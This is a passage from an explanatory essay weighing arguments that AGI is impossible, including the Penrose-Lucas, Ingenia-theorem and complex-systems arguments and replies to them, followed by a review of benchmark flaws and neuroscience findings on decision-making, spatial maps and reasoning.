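2. When *E* is large enough, the superposition collapses.
3. Nature chooses one pattern of shapes, and no computer could calculate which.
4. That pattern alters the strength of many connections between neurons at once.

Only the third step would make the brain non-computable, and Penrose has no theory of how the choice works. He admits that his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable are far from conclusive. In a very similar theory by the physicist Lajos Diósi, the choice is purely random, and random choices would not help anyone recognise a mathematical truth. Penrose also notes that Gödel's reasoning applies to machines with a built-in device that can tell whether any given ordinary program stops, so the missing physics would have to surpass those machines too.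 His argument would therefore exclude nearly any mechanism that physicists could specify precisely, which is a reason to doubt it.

Another problem is decoherence, in which collisions with surrounding molecules and stray electric fields destroy the superposition. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would survive for about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds, while neurons take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second to act. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition. They calculated a time of 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds, still at least 250 times shorter than the required 25 milliseconds, and suggested that gels and layers of charge around the microtubules could extend it enough.

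The more recent evidence is indirect. In 2024, researchers at Wellesley College reported that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Michael Wiest, who led the work, argued in a 2025 review that this and other experiments support a quantum theory of consciousness. The result is evidence that microtubules affect how anaesthetics work. But the drug could have caused the delay by disturbing the scaffolding and transport inside cells, without any lasting superposition, and the experiment did not test whether anything in the brain is non-computable.

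If Penrose is right about all of this, no digital computer can fully reproduce human understanding, and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is false. AGI could still be possible, because brains would be physical objects that use the new physics, and engineers might learn to build other devices that use it. Penrose thinks natural selection could have exploited non-computable processes.

Lucas also left room for artificial minds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if his argument is correct, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. But Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complex construction might start to answer Gödel's questions correctly. He would then say its maker had created a mind, and would not call it a machine. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained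 that he had set out to show that minds are not Turing machines.

### Undecidability and the simulation of the universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, extend this kind of argument from minds to the whole universe:

1. A final theory of physics would be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's theorem, some truths about the universe would then have no proof in the theory. Faizal and colleagues suggest that the exact states of black holes might be among them.
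3. So a complete account of the universe needs a non-algorithmic way of settling truths.
4. Every simulation is algorithmic, so no simulation can reproduce the universe.

They support step 3 with the Lucas-Penrose argument, which they say shows that people can grasp truths beyond formal proof. They also list problems in physics that no algorithm can solve in general, such as whether a given system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium.

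Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that people who argue from Gödel's theorem against artificial general intelligence confuse proving facts about a process with running it. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three becomes alive, and every other cell is dead. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down, but even a child can work out each step by applying the rules.

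Redden's objection defeats step 4 unless getting from one moment to the next in nature requires solving one of these unsolvable problems. Faizal and colleagues suggest a candidate, the collapse of superpositions that Penrose attributes to gravity. But no experiment has shown that gravity causes such a collapse, or that an algorithm could not reproduce the result. Likewise, an emulated brain would only have to calculate what happens next from its present state and the signals reaching it, and wouldn't need a proof of everything it was ever going to do.

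Another recent argument, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), has a similar form but claims much less. It concludes that for any AI system that people trust never to make a false claim, there are problems that a person can solve and the system can't. The person has this advantage because they can use that trust as a premise, as Lucas did when he assumed that his machine was consistent. The paper expressly does not aim to show that human reasoning differs from that of every AI system.

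## Arguments that the right program could never be found

Penrose believes that no program could match a human mathematician. Other opponents of AGI concede that a suitable program may exist but deny that anyone could ever find it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor said that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

People who argue that the right program could never be found don't need to assume a vital force, so the comparison with vitalism doesn't address their argument. They can even accept that thinking is a kind of computation, but they have to show that every way of looking for the program will fail. Of the two most developed attempts to show this, one relies on a theorem about learning and the other on the mathematics of complex systems.

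### An engineer with perfect data

The theorem comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a program that learns from examples to behave like a human being. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia has much better conditions than any real company. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia can request as many random examples as needed and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The paper also assumes, for the sake of argument, that human behaviour results from computation, so a program that reproduces it exists. It argues that if the task is hopeless under these conditions, it is hopeless for real engineers too.

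They write each situation *s* as a string of *n* binary digits, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour would be human. The program only has to beat the random choice by ε(n), which can be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed *d*. For example, if five of 100 possible behaviours are human, ε(n) is 1/n<sup>2</sup> and *n* is 100, a program passes by behaving like a human 5.01% of the time. Ingenia doesn't need to succeed on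 every attempt either, only with a probability that is not negligible in the same sense.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their "Ingenia Theorem" is that it is intractable, meaning that it can be solved in principle, but only with resources that grow too fast with the size of the problem, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that needs *n*<sup>3</sup> steps takes a million steps, which a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

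### How the proof works

To cover every learning method at once, van Rooij and colleagues show that any fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. His result, like most intractability results, assumes that P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproved. Roughly, P ≠ NP means that for some problems, checking a solution is quick but finding one is not.

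In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives examples that each pair a string of digits with a single further digit, 0 or 1. The solver also has a promise that one of these statements is true:

- Some short, efficient program predicts the further digit perfectly.
- No short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss.

The solver has to say which. This sounds easy, because the two cases are so far apart, but it is not. The proof then runs as follows:

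1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give the method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the further digits as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat the process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists, because otherwise no short program could have beaten one.
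5. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because Ingenia's method would have found something better than chance.
6. So Ingenia could solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Nobody can, so Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, however human it looks. They also argue that engineers cannot get around the theorem by building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to build the pieces and join them would be a fast way to build the whole. They accept that AGI is possible in principle and argue mainly against the claim that it is inevitable.

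### Whether human behaviour is arbitrary

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap at step 2. Ingenia needs a method that learns human behaviour, but step 2 applies it to strings of digits that have nothing to do with people. A method could work on the human examples and fail on the others. Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof succeeds only if Ingenia's method has to work on examples from any source that a computer can sample quickly. The appendix to the original paper does require this, but the theorem is then about learning in general. It shows only that there are patterns that no fast learner can learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

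Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. The proof doesn't depend on the examples being about people, so someone could replace human behaviour with ImageNet's labels and "prove" that no program can feasibly learn to classify the pictures, although a neural network learned to do this in 2012. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

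A problem can be intractable in general even though many particular cases are easy. For example, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a list of cities, but the answer is obvious if all the cities lie along one road. Human behaviour may be an easier case because it has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. A learning method can also have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to look for some kinds of pattern before others. The 2012 network had a bias that suits photographs. Perhaps no one will find the bias that suits human thought, but nobody has proved that.

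Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour has no such limits, since a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Someone who encrypts messages with a secret key, for instance, produces strings that no learner could predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people have to write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation, and that examples with those steps included may be much easier to learn from. A simpler answer is that other people couldn't predict the encrypted messages either. An AGI only has to do what a capable person could do, which is to encrypt a message when given the key and the procedure.

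Some evidence also suggests that human behaviour is learnable in the way the theorem would rule out. If the theorem applied to human writing, no feasible program could do even slightly better than chance as passages grew longer. But language models predict the next word of a text far better than a random choice from the dictionary would, and their predictions generally improve when they have more of the text. The theorem concerns situations of unlimited size, so no observation can strictly contradict it, but this improvement is the opposite of what one would expect if human writing were a hard case.

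Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have answered Guerzhoy in print. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion in an article for psychologists, where they warn against mistaking AI systems for minds or for theories of minds. In Radboud University's announcement of the article, they compare such systems to tide tables, which sailors used to predict when the tide would turn long before anyone could explain why. This is a good reason not to treat a language model as an explanation of thinking, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. But a machine that did everything people can do would be an AGI even if it explained nothing. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved it impossible to learn human behaviour from examples.

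### Why Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can model a mind

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a broader claim, which covers every method and not just learning from examples. In simplified form, their argument is:

1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
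3. Writing such software requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

They call a system "complex" when the way its parts interact depends on the context, energy flows in and out so that the system never comes to rest, and the range of possible states itself changes over time. Their examples include turbulent water, conversations and all living things. They call a computer chip a logic system instead, even though it has billions of parts, because it follows fixed rules that engineers can write down. They conclude that no machine will ever have even the general intelligence of a crow.

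Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is misleading because such a machine would break a law of physics, and they hold that brains obey all of them. They say they mean mathematical impossibility, as in the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. He distinguishes a "logical cannot" (no mathematical method could ever model a complex system) from an "epistemic cannot" (no known method does). Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical version, but most of their evidence is a survey of existing methods. They add that a suitable new method would be a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg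 did not believe it would ever come. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus. He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith's main textbook on complex systems describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

Landgrebe and Smith do not appeal to a vital force, but part of their argument resembles Driesch's. They draw a conclusion about all mathematics from the mathematics people have, much as he drew one about all mechanisms from those he could think of.

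### A gamble that ruins most players

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith restated the mathematical core of their case in terms of ergodic processes, in which the long-run average of a quantity X(t) equals its average over all possible cases:

lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> X(t) dt = E[X]

They illustrate the opposite with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is

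½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the gamble seems to offer a gain of 5% a round. But a player who wins as often as they lose multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. The factor for one round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, which is a loss of about 5%.

| Rounds, starting with $100 | Average over all possible players | Player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
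| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven is ahead. A few of them have become so rich that they raise the average across all players. Anyone who relied on that average to decide whether to play would probably lose money.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. Engineers train a program to reduce its average error on a set of examples, and they treat this as an estimate of its error in use:

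average training error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

Here *f* is the program, x<sub>i</sub> is an input, y<sub>i</sub> is the correct output, and ℓ measures how far the program's answer is from y<sub>i</sub>. The estimate is reliable only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up equally often in both. *Deep Learning with Python*, a textbook, gives the example of a program trained on ImageNet that mistakes a leopard-print sofa for a leopard because its training examples included no such sofas. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings never stop changing in ways that make new cases differ from old ones, so no sample of past behaviour is ever adequate.

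The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy for a program to handle. If a player stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round, a win multiplies their total wealth by 1.125 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. The factor for a typical round is the square root of 1.125 × 0.9, or about 1.006, so the typical player now slowly gets richer. A short program can find this strategy and follow it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, which has no such regularity. Their argument therefore depends on the rules changing, rather than on the process being non-ergodic. If the rules may change, a program trained on the past isn't guaranteed to succeed, but it won't necessarily fail.

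Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger argument against people who rely on the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that suitable settings for the network exist, not that training will find them, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate.

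### Whether a model has to be perfect

Rapaport's main objection is that AGI does not need a perfect model of the brain or of anything else. Human abilities vary, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith write, for example, that a self-driving car needs the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport answers that human drivers lack that reliability, and that the important question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total.

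He adds that leaving things out can be an advantage. A hot-air balloon pilot who tried to track every atom in the balloon would be too busy to fly it. In 1985 the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that all thinking has to ignore most of the world, because anyone who took everything into account would be unable to act. If Smith was right, people manage with partial models too, and a machine could be intelligent without a complete model of its surroundings or itself.

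Rapaport also questions whether emulating a brain is the only way to engineer intelligence. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. The existence of rockets is a good answer to the ladder argument, but nobody has yet settled whether there is another way to build an AGI. Still, the burden of proof is on Landgrebe and Smith, because their conclusion depends on there being no other way.

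Their reply to the point about partial models, in a passage that Rapaport quotes, is that even an approximation of a complex system is "predestined to fail" because its results move exponentially further from reality. This is a serious problem for forecasts, but less of one for a system that can watch what happens and respond. When someone balances a metre-long stick on a fingertip, small errors also grow exponentially. A lean of one millimetre would bring the stick down within about two seconds if the person did nothing. A child can still keep it upright by watching it and moving a hand, even though nobody could predict its movements a minute ahead. Engineering students build simple machines that balance a stick this way.

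### How people cope with change

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". They agree that people have this ability but think machines cannot have it.

"Without any preparation" is an exaggeration, because a person who meets a new situation has a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution and by everything that has happened since birth. All of this preparation took place in the past, but it still lets people learn to drive, which their ancestors did not evolve to do, and hold conversations unlike any they have had before. If this preparation were useless once the surroundings changed, people would be as helpless as Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to be.

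They therefore need to say what brains do that a program can't. As materialists, they can't appeal to anything beyond physics, and Rapaport asks whether they think humans have a "mysterious, vitalistic ability" that machines lack. One ordinary explanation for how people cope with change is that the world never changes in every respect at once. Gravity, arithmetic and most of a language's grammar stay the same from year to year, so a driver in an unfamiliar city has to learn a new map but not a new kind of traffic light. People also try things, see what happens, adjust and remember the result.

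Machines can do all of these things to some extent. Remembering has been the hardest, as GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage suggests. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it could keep its earlier reasoning. These results describe particular systems and don't show that a machine could adapt as widely as a person, but they also give no evidence that only a brain could.

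Landgrebe and Smith also argue that much of human intelligence is unconscious know-how, for which nobody could ever collect training data. Few people can explain how they ride a bicycle, but a robot that practised riding one would produce its own data from its attempts and falls, as a child does.

### What benchmarks can and cannot show

Supporters of AGI often answer such arguments by pointing to rising test scores. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the tests are unreliable. One of their main examples is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026, when the best models were scoring nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset checked by people, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4%. They also found that models from several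 companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, probably because the solutions were in their training data.

A newer version, SWE-bench Pro, draws partly on private software that models are unlikely to have seen. The leading models scored only about 23% on it at release. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems are also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only some of the difference.

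Landgrebe and Smith have similar complaints about other tests. Some companies entered many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. When researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some models could fill it in, which suggests that the questions had been in their training data. Programs that mark other programs' answers tend to give long ones higher marks. Landgrebe and Smith attribute these failures to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

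Their criticism is fair, but some of the flaws that OpenAI found make models look worse than they are, because the tests rejected correct solutions. Leaked answers also can't explain every success, since an unsolved mathematical problem has no published solution to memorise.

Landgrebe and Smith say that failed benchmarks do not prove their thesis that no machine will ever have general intelligence, because a test's faults are evidence only about the test. But they predict that tests built from constantly renewed material, kept out of training, will show that machines can't cope with sequences of words or symbols they have never met. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar, and Astra's scores on it count against the prediction, although the test's environments are much simpler than everyday life.

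### Evolution as a search that succeeded

Natural selection produced human brains without a theory of intelligence, a mathematical model of the nervous system, or examples of human behaviour to copy.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, turns this into a dilemma for people who think minds are physical but that no physical process could feasibly produce one. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced organisms that talk. So either P = NP, and problems of this kind are easier than nearly everyone believes, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe that something so unlikely happened.

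Opponents could reply that evolution had far more time than engineers have, and Van Rooij and Guest emphasise that people build AI systems in months or years, not millions of years. But time alone cannot explain evolution's success. Even if 10<sup>50</sup> organisms had lived, which is a generous estimate, and each had tested a different random set of genes, that blind search would be expected to find one particular string of only about 166 binary digits. The human genome contains about six billion. This comparison overstates the difficulty, because many different genomes might produce an intelligent animal, but the gap is so large that the search can't have been blind. Selection built on small changes that were already useful, and training a neural network also works by many small improvements.

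It is harder to rule out that evolution found intelligence by luck. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, anyone able to think about the question would be living on such a planet. Crows are some evidence against pure luck, because birds and mammals evolved their cleverness largely separately. But human language seems to have evolved only once, so the last step to human intelligence may have been very unlikely.

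Evolution counts against the conclusion of van Rooij and colleagues that creating a mind like ours is intractable by any method. They can defend it only by saying that people were very lucky to evolve, or that engineers can't use whatever made evolution's search so much better than blind search. Evolution does not refute their narrower Ingenia Theorem, because natural selection never had to learn human behaviour from samples.

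Evolution produced an intelligent system although nobody had a model that could predict its behaviour, which is a problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They could answer that evolution worked with living tissue, whereas every program is itself a mathematical model. But engineers who train a network don't need the finished model in advance, or to understand it afterwards. Landgrebe and Smith accept that training has produced models of parts of complex systems, such as the grammar of a language, and deny only that it could do the same for the whole range of human abilities. Their argument gives no way to calculate the limit of what training can model. Evolution doesn't show where that limit is either, and since it took nearly four billion years to produce a human brain, it is a poor guide to how long engineers would need.

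## What neuroscience explains about thinking and what it does not

Some people who doubt that AGI is possible say that nobody can build a mind until someone understands the brain, while some who think it is possible expect brain maps to show soon how thinking works. Judging either claim requires knowing what an explanation of thinking would contain and how much of it neuroscientists already have.

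### What it means to understand an adding machine

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, use a scheme that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio set out in 1982. Someone who understands an information-processing system at every level knows what problem it solves, what procedure it follows, and how its physical parts carry out the procedure. For the adding circuit in a computer chip, the answers are short:

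- **Problem:** find the sum of two numbers.
- **Procedure:** write both numbers in binary and add them column by column from the right, carrying a 1 whenever a column contains two of them.
- **Parts:** transistors, which are tiny switches, wired together into gates.

In the rightmost column, the circuit has to produce these results:

| First digit | Second digit | Digit to write | Digit to carry |
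|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A gate that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 supplies the digit to write, and a gate that outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 supplies the digit to carry. The other columns need a few more gates to add the incoming carry.

Knowledge at one level doesn't guarantee knowledge at another. An old cash register adds in tens with toothed wheels, while a computer chip adds in binary with transistors, so knowing only that a device adds doesn't tell you what is inside it. Someone with a complete list of the chip's transistors might also never realise that some of them work together to add numbers.

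Marr's scheme assumes that a brain processes information as a computer does, which some researchers doubt. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), a podcast episode from December, Luiz Pessoa, Xaq Pitkow and Luis Favela debate whether and how brains "compute" cognition. The answer would change what an explanation of cognition looks like. But it wouldn't settle whether a computer could simulate a brain, since computers simulate the weather even though few people think clouds compute.

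### How an animal decides between left and right

The most complete explanations concern very simple decisions. In experiments that Michael Shadlen, William Newsome and their colleagues began in the 1990s, a monkey watches dots on a screen. Most move at random, but some drift together to the left or right, and the monkey earns a reward by looking in the direction of the drift. While it watches, certain neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, fire faster and faster if the monkey is going to choose the direction they favour. Their firing rate rises quickly when the drift is obvious and slowly when it is faint. Either way, the monkey moves its eyes shortly after the rate reaches roughly the same level.

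This fits a procedure that mathematicians already knew. The problem is to choose correctly from unreliable evidence without taking too long, and the procedure is to keep a running total and stop when one side is far enough ahead. In a simplified version, each glimpse of the screen favours the correct side with probability *p*, and the animal chooses as soon as one side leads by *k* glimpses. The probability of a correct choice is then

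P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

If each glimpse is right 60% of the time, the results are:

| Lead required | Correct choices | Average number of glimpses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 3 | 77% | 8 |
| 5 | 88% | 19 |
| 10 | 98% | 48 |

The procedure explains why people who hurry make more mistakes, since they settle for a smaller lead. It also explains why easy decisions are faster. If each glimpse is right 70% of the time, a lead of five takes only about 12 glimpses.

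Neuroscientists are less sure which parts of the brain accumulate the evidence for a decision. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, point out that silencing a region that seems to accumulate evidence sometimes has little effect on the animal's choices. Other regions must therefore be involved, but most researchers had recorded from only a few regions at a time.

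Meshulam and colleagues belong to the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration set up to record from the whole brain during a single task. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice in the same way. A striped patch, sometimes too faint to see, appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to move the patch to the centre. The patch appeared on one side 80% of the time for an average of 51 trials, and then the favoured side switched without warning. When no patch was visible, the mice still earned their reward on 58.7% of trials, because they had noticed which side was more likely.

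The researchers inserted 699 probes and recorded 621,733 units across 279 brain areas. A unit is a single neuron or a few that the software couldn't separate, and 75,708 units passed strict tests for being single neurons. The difference in activity between left and right patches appeared first in the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, and was near its peak there after about 34 milliseconds. It followed in the primary visual cortex at about 42 milliseconds, and in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain at 100 to 120.

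After allowing for other influences, the researchers found that only 0.5% of neurons responded to which side the patch was on. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the activity of 4% of neurons reflected the coming choice. These neurons were spread across the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. The reward, or the licking that went with it, affected activity in nearly every area.

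Researchers can follow a decision from the eye to the paw without finding a stage that requires anything beyond cells and signals. But they can't yet say which of the many brain areas involved make the decision and which just receive the result, because the recordings show only correlations. Most of the recorded activity was unrelated to the task. Some of it may reflect fidgeting, and nobody knows what the rest is for.

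### Maps of places and ideas

The discovery of place cells is another success. As *The hippocampus as a generative model* recounts, the psychologist Edward Tolman found that rats that had explored a maze could take shortcuts they had never used, and he proposed that they carry a "cognitive map". In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the first physical evidence for such a map. They recorded 76 cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and eight were place cells, which fired mainly when the rat was in a particular part of a platform.

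In 2005 the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. A path can line up with this pattern in six directions, so the combined signal from many grid cells rises and falls once for every 60 degrees that the animal's direction changes. Brain scanners can detect this sixfold rhythm in people.

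Researchers also detect the sixfold rhythm when nobody is moving. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu and her colleagues showed people pictures of birds whose necks and legs changed length. Neck length and leg length can serve as the two axes of a map, so that a change in the bird's shape is a movement across it. The sixfold rhythm appeared as people imagined these changes. According to *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, such signals are especially clear in part of the frontal cortex, and researchers have found similar ones in macaques. The brain may therefore use the same method to navigate a room and a set of ideas. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* describes a computer model that does this by treating both as networks of points joined by relations. The model shows that a single mechanism could do both jobs, though brains may not use that mechanism.

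Recordings of single neurons in people bear more directly on reasoning. In Courellis and colleagues' *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons played a game with four pictures. The correct response to each picture was either a left or a right button. Every 15 to 32 trials, all four correct answers reversed without warning. A player who had learned that the answers reversed together could infer from one mistake that the other three had changed too.

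Only some patients worked it out. The researchers analysed 2,694 neurons, 494 of them in the hippocampus, and tested whether a weighted sum of firing rates could reveal which set of answers was in force. They called the neurons' code abstract if a sum fitted to some conditions also worked on others. In the hippocampus, an abstract code for the current set of answers appeared only in sessions in which patients made the inference, and it was missing on trials they got wrong. Five patients who had failed at first succeeded after an experimenter explained the rule during a break of a few minutes, and instruction produced the same kind of code as trial and error.

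This is strong evidence that such a code is related to inference, but it doesn't prove that the code causes the inference, because nobody altered the neurons to see whether the patients' answers changed. Barron and colleagues, in *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* (2020), also found a correlation. The hippocampus was more active when people and mice correctly linked a sound to an outcome they had never experienced together with it.

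### Thinking without words

Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have shown that the brain largely separates language from reasoning. When people in a scanner read sentences and strings of nonsense words, a set of regions, mostly on the left side, responds much more strongly to the sentences. When the same people do arithmetic or hold a list of locations in memory, these regions hardly respond, and others become active.

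Brain damage provides stronger evidence, because it shows what people can still do without a brain region. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and her colleagues tested three men with severe damage to the language areas. The men couldn't reliably tell who did what in a sentence such as "The man killed the lion", but they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve sums with brackets. Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought doesn't require it.

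The men had all learned arithmetic before their injuries, so the experiment leaves open how much language people need in order to learn to reason. Researchers also haven't found a single brain region for reasoning. *The Reasoning Brain*, an editorial introducing a collection of experiments, concludes that different reasoning tasks rely on different parts of a varied network. The separation of language and reasoning in the brain also doesn't settle whether a machine could learn to reason from text. A machine might combine functions that the brain separates, just as a bird gets both lift and thrust from its wings while an aeroplane gets lift from its wings and thrust from its engines.

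### What remains unexplained

Nobody knows how neurons combine familiar ideas into a new thought. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" use the same words, so neurons that respond to dogs, men and biting would be active for both. Something else must record who bit whom. Researchers have found pieces of an answer. According to *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), a cell that responds to a particular noun responds again when a reader reaches a pronoun that refers to it. The brain thus links a word like "she" to the right person, but this doesn't explain how it forms a new thought about her.

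Learning raises the problem of credit assignment. When a tennis player hits a ball into the net, some of the brain's roughly hundred trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) should change and most should stay as they are. Artificial networks solve this problem by backpropagation, which calculates how much a small change in each connection's strength *w* would alter the error *E* and then adjusts the connection accordingly:

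Δw = −η ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose a signal *x* passes through two connections in a row, so that the output is *y* = *w*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*, and the target is *t*. If the error is half the square of the difference between them, then

∂E/∂w<sub>1</sub> = (y − t) w<sub>2</sub> x

The right adjustment to the first connection depends on *w*<sub>2</sub>, the strength of the second. A computer can look up *w*<sub>2</sub>, but in the brain no known mechanism carries information about a synapse's strength back to an earlier synapse.

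Brains do have a signal that tracks success. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that neurons releasing the chemical dopamine fire when a monkey gets juice it didn't expect, and fall silent when expected juice fails to arrive. Their firing matches the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted. But dopamine reaches vast numbers of synapses at once, so it can't by itself identify which ones were responsible for the result. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and his colleagues showed that an artificial network can learn even if error signals travel back through fixed random connections, so the calculation doesn't require *w*<sub>2</sub>. Whether brains do anything similar is unknown.

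Plans and abstractions must also be stored somewhere. A person who decides in March to visit Rome in October keeps the plan through months of sleep and other activity, so it can't consist of continuous firing. Most neuroscientists think that lasting memories depend on changes in synapses. In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory marked the cells that were active when a mouse learned to fear a box, and later made the mouse freeze in a different box by switching those cells on with light. But nobody can tell what an unfamiliar mouse fears by examining its synapses, let alone identify a person's travel plans that way.

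Unlike the explanatory gap between brain activity and experience, these questions are about how a system does something. A mechanism would answer them, but finding it is difficult.

### A test on a chip

Many neuroscientists hope that larger datasets will reveal such mechanisms. Jonas and Kording tested this hope on a system whose workings they already knew, the MOS 6502 processor. This 1970s chip powered the Apple I, and a nearly identical one ran the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502's silicon under a microscope and traced all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The resulting simulation could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

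Jonas and Kording treated the games as the chip's behaviour and applied standard methods from neuroscience:

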